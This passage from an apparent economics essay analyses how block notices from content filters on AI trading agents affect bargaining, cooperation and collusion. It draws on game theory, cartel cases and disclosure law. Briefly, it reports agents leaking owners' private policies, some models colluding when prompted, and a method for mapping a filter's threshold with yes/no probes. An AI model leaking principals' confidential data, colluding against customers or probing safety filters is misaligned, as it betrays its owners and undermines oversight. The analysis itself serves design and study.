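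The counting rule, the fee and contrite tit-for-tat all remain useful because they respond to the missing quote, whatever caused it. A limit of 10 notices in 100 rounds allows a seller about five provoked blocks, just as it allows about five false claims. Attestation can make the limit more accurate because it lets the marketplace reliably count blocks across many sellers and estimate the normal block rate. If many sellers provoke blocks, that estimate will be too high and the limit too generous.

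## What a block notice gives away

A true notice from an honest operator can still harm the seller's agent and the company it acts for, because the buyer's agent can match the notice to its own request. If it asked for a price on 200 litres of acetone at 99.5% purity and got a block notice back, the blocked message was almost certainly about that acetone, even if the notice named no subject. The notice also reveals a limit on what the seller's agent can say, which the buyer can use in bargaining.

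### How the buyer's offer changes

Suppose the acetone costs the seller 400 to supply and the buyer would pay up to 700. When both agents can talk freely, they settle halfway at 550, so each gains 150. If no quote arrives, the buyer makes its own offer of either 550 or 420.

Any seller accepts an offer of 550 at once. If the buyer offers 420, a seller whose agent can quote freely makes a counter-offer of 550, and the delay costs the buyer 50, so the buyer gains 100. But if a filter blocks every price the seller's agent writes, the seller can only accept or refuse. It accepts 420, because a profit of 20 is better than none, and the buyer gains 280.

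Let p be the probability that the filter would also stop the seller's next quote. The low offer is worth 280p + 100(1 − p) to the buyer, which is more than 150 if p is above about 28%. In the earlier one-round example, the filter stopped an ordinary message in 12% of silent rounds, 34% of rounds with a generic error and 51% of rounds with a notice. If the filter would stop the same quote again and all other sellers can quote freely, these percentages are the values of p, so the buyer should offer 550 after silence and 420 after an error or a notice. The notice therefore costs an honest seller 130 compared with silence.

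The seller is in a weak position here because it has no other way to name a price. The form for blocked sellers described earlier, with fields for price, purity and delivery date, would let it make a counter-offer, which would remove the buyer's advantage.

Disclosing some limits helps the seller. Suppose its filter enforces a company pricing policy and stops any quote or acceptance below 500. A buyer that knows this gains nothing by offering 420 and must offer at least 500 to get a deal, so the seller earns at least 100 on any sale. The limit has this effect only if the buyer knows about it.

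Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found a similar effect in Australian petrol retailing. Five large retailers shared their station prices through a private platform every 15 or 30 minutes. After an antitrust settlement, one left and lost access to its rivals' prices, while the other four could still see its prices. Margins then rose by 5.9 cents per litre at the retailer that left and by 3.4 cents at the others, increases of about 50%, although the government had expected more competition. Byrne and colleagues argue that a retailer that can't react quickly is in effect committed to its price. It charges more, and its rivals raise their prices by less, so they take some of its customers. The retailer that lost the data gained least, with profits up 4% compared with 38% to 77% for its rivals. Restricting what one side knows can therefore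 raise prices for everyone, which is a reason for caution about notices that only some traders receive.

An agent that explains its own block may reveal far more than a standard notice would. In the runs that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied, buyers' agents routinely disclosed their owners' private spending policies to sellers. In a dispute over a service failure, a vendor's agent revealed details about the cause despite instructions to keep them private. The two sides still filed matching settlements of $24,000 that passed all ten checks on the outcome, so the vendor could not have detected the leak from the result.

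An attacker can also use notices to map a filter, since seven yes-or-no answers are enough to find a threshold among 100 possible values.

### Whether better information helps cooperation

Kandori (1992), in *The Use of Information in Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, shows that players can sustain a wider range of payoffs when their signals about one another become more informative. The statistician David Blackwell defined one signal as more informative than another if adding random noise to the first could reproduce the second. Players lose nothing by having the better signal, because they can always agree to act as though they had the noisier one. Likewise, traders who both see public block notices can agree to ignore them and treat every silence alike.

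Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) gives conditions under which better information makes cooperation harder. It studies firms that divide a market so that each sells only in its home region. Better information makes cheating on this agreement easier to detect and helps firms adapt their prices to demand, but it also helps each firm choose the most profitable way to cheat.

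The main theorem assumes that a firm always notices when a rival enters its home region and needs no information about other regions to set its own price. These assumptions rule out the two benefits of better information. Better information then only makes cheating more tempting, so firms have to be more patient to keep the agreement.

In an example with invented numbers, two acetone suppliers have each agreed to stay out of the other's region. The rival's customer pays 10 in weeks of strong demand and 6 in weeks of weak demand, and the two are equally likely. An intruder would spend 4 to supply that customer and lose 5 in future profits by breaking the agreement.

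A supplier that knows demand is strong can charge just under 10 and gain almost 6, so it breaks the agreement. Without that knowledge, it can charge just under 6, which always wins the customer and gains almost 2, or just under 10, which wins half the time and gains almost 3 on average. Both gains are less than 5, so it stays out.

Agreeing to ignore the extra information doesn't help here. If a firm privately knows this is a good week to cheat, nobody can make it act as though it didn't. The table compares the assumptions with the solvent trade.

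| Assumption | Kandori | Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem | Solvent trade behind a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the signals | All players | Each firm sees its own | Depends on who receives the notice |
| Whether players can detect cheating without better information | Only imperfectly | Always | Only imperfectly, since a missing quote may be a block |
| Whether conditions change from round to round | No | Yes, and firms don't fully observe them | Yes, if the filter is stricter on some orders or at some times |

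The solvent trade is closer to Kandori's setting in how detection works, and detection matters most for a weekly exchange of forecasts and quotes. A block notice makes a missing quote much less ambiguous, so less patient traders can cooperate.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's concern applies when one block predicts the next. In one of their examples, firms use the same signal to detect intruders and to learn about demand elsewhere, and collusion is easiest when that signal has intermediate precision. The more persistent demand is, the less precise the best signal is. If demand is independent from week to week, past demand doesn't help a firm choose when to cheat, and full precision is best.

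A notice about a one-off block should do the seller little harm, because the seller will probably be able to quote next week. But if the filter stops the same quote every week, the notice lets the buyer predict when the seller can't answer and make its low offers then.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also construct a case in which transparency prevents collusion even though demand and costs never change. They prove it for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, which means firms value a payoff next round at about 15% of the same payoff now. The result can still hold when one of the two firms is far more patient, if its rival's market is 100 times as valuable as its own. This shows that the effect can exist in a stable market, but it is weak evidence about two patient traders of similar size.

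### Cooperation at the customer's expense

A block notice can also help people collude. Suppose two acetone suppliers have secretly agreed on a price, and their agents confirm it to each other every week. If a filter blocks one confirmation without notice, the supplier expecting it may suspect cheating and cut its price, which benefits the paint maker. If that supplier is notified of the block, it has an explanation for the missing message, and the agreement survives. Notices raise colluding suppliers' payoffs just as they raise honest traders', but the colluders gain at their customers' expense.

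An experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002) supports this concern. According to Aoyagi and colleagues, the experimenters occasionally altered players' payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and players colluded less when they were not told about the alteration afterwards than when they were. Explaining an accident afterwards therefore seems to help collusion survive it, just as a block notice would help honest traders keep cooperating after one.

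Members of real cartels have put considerable effort into explaining their behaviour to one another. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) describes the cartel in lysine, a feed additive, which lasted from the early 1990s to mid-1995. Five producers each sent their monthly sales to a manager at one of them, Ajinomoto, who compiled a spreadsheet for quarterly meetings. A company that had sold more than its quota had to buy lysine from companies that had sold less. A citric acid cartel used a similar scheme and had Swiss auditors check the figures, and its members' output stayed very close to the plan.

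The lysine cartel was largely successful even though some producers lied, including Ajinomoto, which hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's own auditors. Harrington and Skrzypacz show that firms can have good reason to report truthfully even if nobody can verify the reports, provided that total demand isn't too volatile. Colluding sellers might therefore manage without attested notices, though with a trusted notice they wouldn't have to police false reports.

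Other cartels deliberately shared less. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe how producers of isostatic graphite in Italy passed round a calculator, each secretly adding its sales, so that everyone saw only the total. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes exchanged individual sales figures until 1998, when it switched to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. The totals let members check their own market shares without revealing the individual figures that would have helped a member cheat. Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, in *The Value of Privacy in Cartels*, study a bidding ring that hid the winning bid from the designated losers when it feared defection, because a loser that didn't know the bid couldn't undercut it accurately.

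This evidence has limits. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that cartel members may simply have been more willing to report their sales if rivals would see only a total. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on totals also divided the market by region or customer, compared with 10 of the 20 others, but the difference is not statistically significant.

Even so, these cases suggest that less detailed notices would still help colluders. A bare notice explains a missing message without revealing the price in it, so it is close to what the more secretive cartels designed for themselves. A marketplace could instead send notices only between buyers and sellers, and leave blocks between competing sellers unexplained. But competitors that also buy from one another, as the lysine and citric acid producers did, could still receive notices.

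The marketplace may want sellers to collude, especially if it earns a commission on their revenue. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) model an intermediary that observes demand and chooses what to reveal to competing sellers. To maximise their joint profit, it reveals the exact level of demand when demand is low. Above a cut-off, it reveals only that demand is high, because sellers that knew demand was exceptionally strong would be tempted to undercut one another. Collusive prices are then higher at every level of demand than they would be if sellers always knew the exact level. The model assumes identical goods and prices that all sellers can see, so it doesn't transfer directly to filter notices, but it gives regulators a reason to ask who chose the categories in a notice, and for whose benefit.

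Current agents might not collude unless someone encourages them to. In the markets that Shekkizhar and colleagues simulated, some models colluded as buyers in almost every run when their prompts encouraged it, while others consistently refused. None colluded without such a prompt.

### When silence is required

The law sometimes forbids an explanation. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank that reports a suspicious transaction may not tell anyone involved in it about the report. Britain's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes such "tipping off" a crime in the regulated sector if it is likely to prejudice an investigation. When a British bank asks the authorities for consent to a suspicious payment, the customer sees only that the money hasn't moved. The bank may have to hold the payment for seven working days, and usually for another 31 days if the authorities refuse.

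Even a vague explanation can reveal too much. In the English case *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*, the bank delayed several of a customer's payments and said only that it was complying with its statutory obligations. According to the customer's claim, a former employee waiting for one of the payments concluded that the bank suspected money laundering and told the police in Zimbabwe. The authorities there then seized the customer's investments, and he sued the bank for more than $300 million. The High Court ruled for the bank in 2012. The former employee was like a counterpart agent that receives a generic block notice and infers the reason for it.

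Silence is also defensible when a notice would expose someone else. If a filter stops the supplier's agent from attaching another customer's price list, a notice that cites "confidential customer data" reveals that the supplier nearly sent it. An agent may also have a duty to its owner to withhold information. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that withholding is loyalty when a negotiator does it, but a failure when a compliance agent does it to cover something up.

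Other laws require reasons. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that restricts a user's content must normally give that user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including whether it used automated tools. US rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle a rejected loan applicant to specific reasons, and a lender can't just say that the applicant failed its scoring system. A notice that said only "a filter stopped this" would not meet that standard.

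These duties protect the person whom the decision restricts. Applied to the solvent trade, they would give an explanation to the seller but not to the buyer. That may be enough to repair the relationship, since contrite tit-for-tat needs only the sender to know about a block and did almost as well as notifying the recipient. It also gives the buyer no new information to use in bargaining.

### Designs between silence and full disclosure

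The table compares six designs using the one-round and bargaining examples above. It assumes that notices are true and that operators follow the same policy for every block.

| Design | What the buyer learns | What leaks | Chance that the seller withheld | Buyer's next offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "blocked" flag | A filter stopped a message | That the seller may be unable to quote on this request | 0% | 420 |
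| Category, such as "chemistry" | What kind of rule applied | The subject and one limit on the agent | 0% | 420 |
| Identity of the blocking party | Whose filter acted | The seller's provider, or an authority's involvement | 0% | 420 |
| Delayed notice | The same as a flag, but later | Little that helps with the current deal | 64% until it arrives, then 0% | 550 until it arrives |
| Published block rate | How often blocks happen overall | Possibly a rival's figures, if there are few sellers | 64% | 550 |
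| One reply for blocks and refusals | The seller's system is working, but no quote is coming | Almost nothing about the cause | 73% | 550 |

A **category** in the notice helps the buyer decide what to do next. If the category is "chemistry", the buyer can ask for the price and the technical details separately. If it is "attempted hijacking", the buyer should be more careful. But if the operator has to keep one reason secret, such as a money-laundering report, and explains every other block, a missing explanation reveals that reason.

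The operator can hide secret cases only by leaving ordinary blocks unexplained too. Suppose the law forbids it to disclose the reason for 5 blocks a month. To keep the chance that an unexplained block is one of those 5 at or below 5%, it must leave at least 95 ordinary blocks unexplained. These must look similar to the secret ones, or the buyer can tell them apart by size, customer or subject.

Naming the **blocking party** helps a buyer who is considering another supplier, because one that uses a different model provider may be able to quote. It also shows competitors which provider the seller uses. A broad label such as "seller's side" or "marketplace" helps the buyer less but keeps the provider's name private.

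A **delayed notice** prevents the buyer from exploiting a block while the deal is still open. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a 1991 result by Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce that delaying information can improve efficiency by leaving players fewer chances to exploit it. But until the notices arrive, the buyer has to excuse every silence, and a dishonest seller can withhold its quotes the whole time. If notices arrive every T rounds and the buyer stops trading after any silence that they don't explain, honesty is at least as good as cheating if:

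δᵀ ≥ c ÷ (b(1 − ε))

With b = 3, c = 2, a 5% block rate and δ = 0.9, T can be at most 3, so weekly traders could wait up to three weeks. If c were 1, they could wait up to nine weeks.

A buyer can use a published block rate to decide how often it can safely forgive silence, though the rate doesn't explain any particular silence. In the earlier comparison of remedies, generous tit-for-tat recovered about three-quarters of the gain from adding true notices to grim punishment.

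The rate can reveal individual figures when there are few sellers. *Information exchange in cartels* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) explains that firms may legally exchange aggregate information, perhaps through a third party, although authorities regard exchanges about costs, prices or sales as anticompetitive. But it also mentions a case in which Japan's competition authority prohibited even totals, because the titanium sponge industry had only two firms and each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. If a marketplace with two acetone sellers reports 12 blocks, a seller that knows it had 5 can work out that its rival had 7.

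A **uniform reply**, such as "we can't quote on this request", is the best of the six at protecting a secret reason. US government agencies do something similar when they refuse to confirm or deny that records exist, which works only if they also refuse when there are none. Because the reply rules out a lost message, the probability that the seller is withholding a quote is 73%, compared with 64% after silence. This makes an honest seller look worse, while a seller that does withhold quotes can still have its refusals mistaken for filter blocks. The reply must also take as long for a block as for a refusal, or the buyer can tell them apart by timing.
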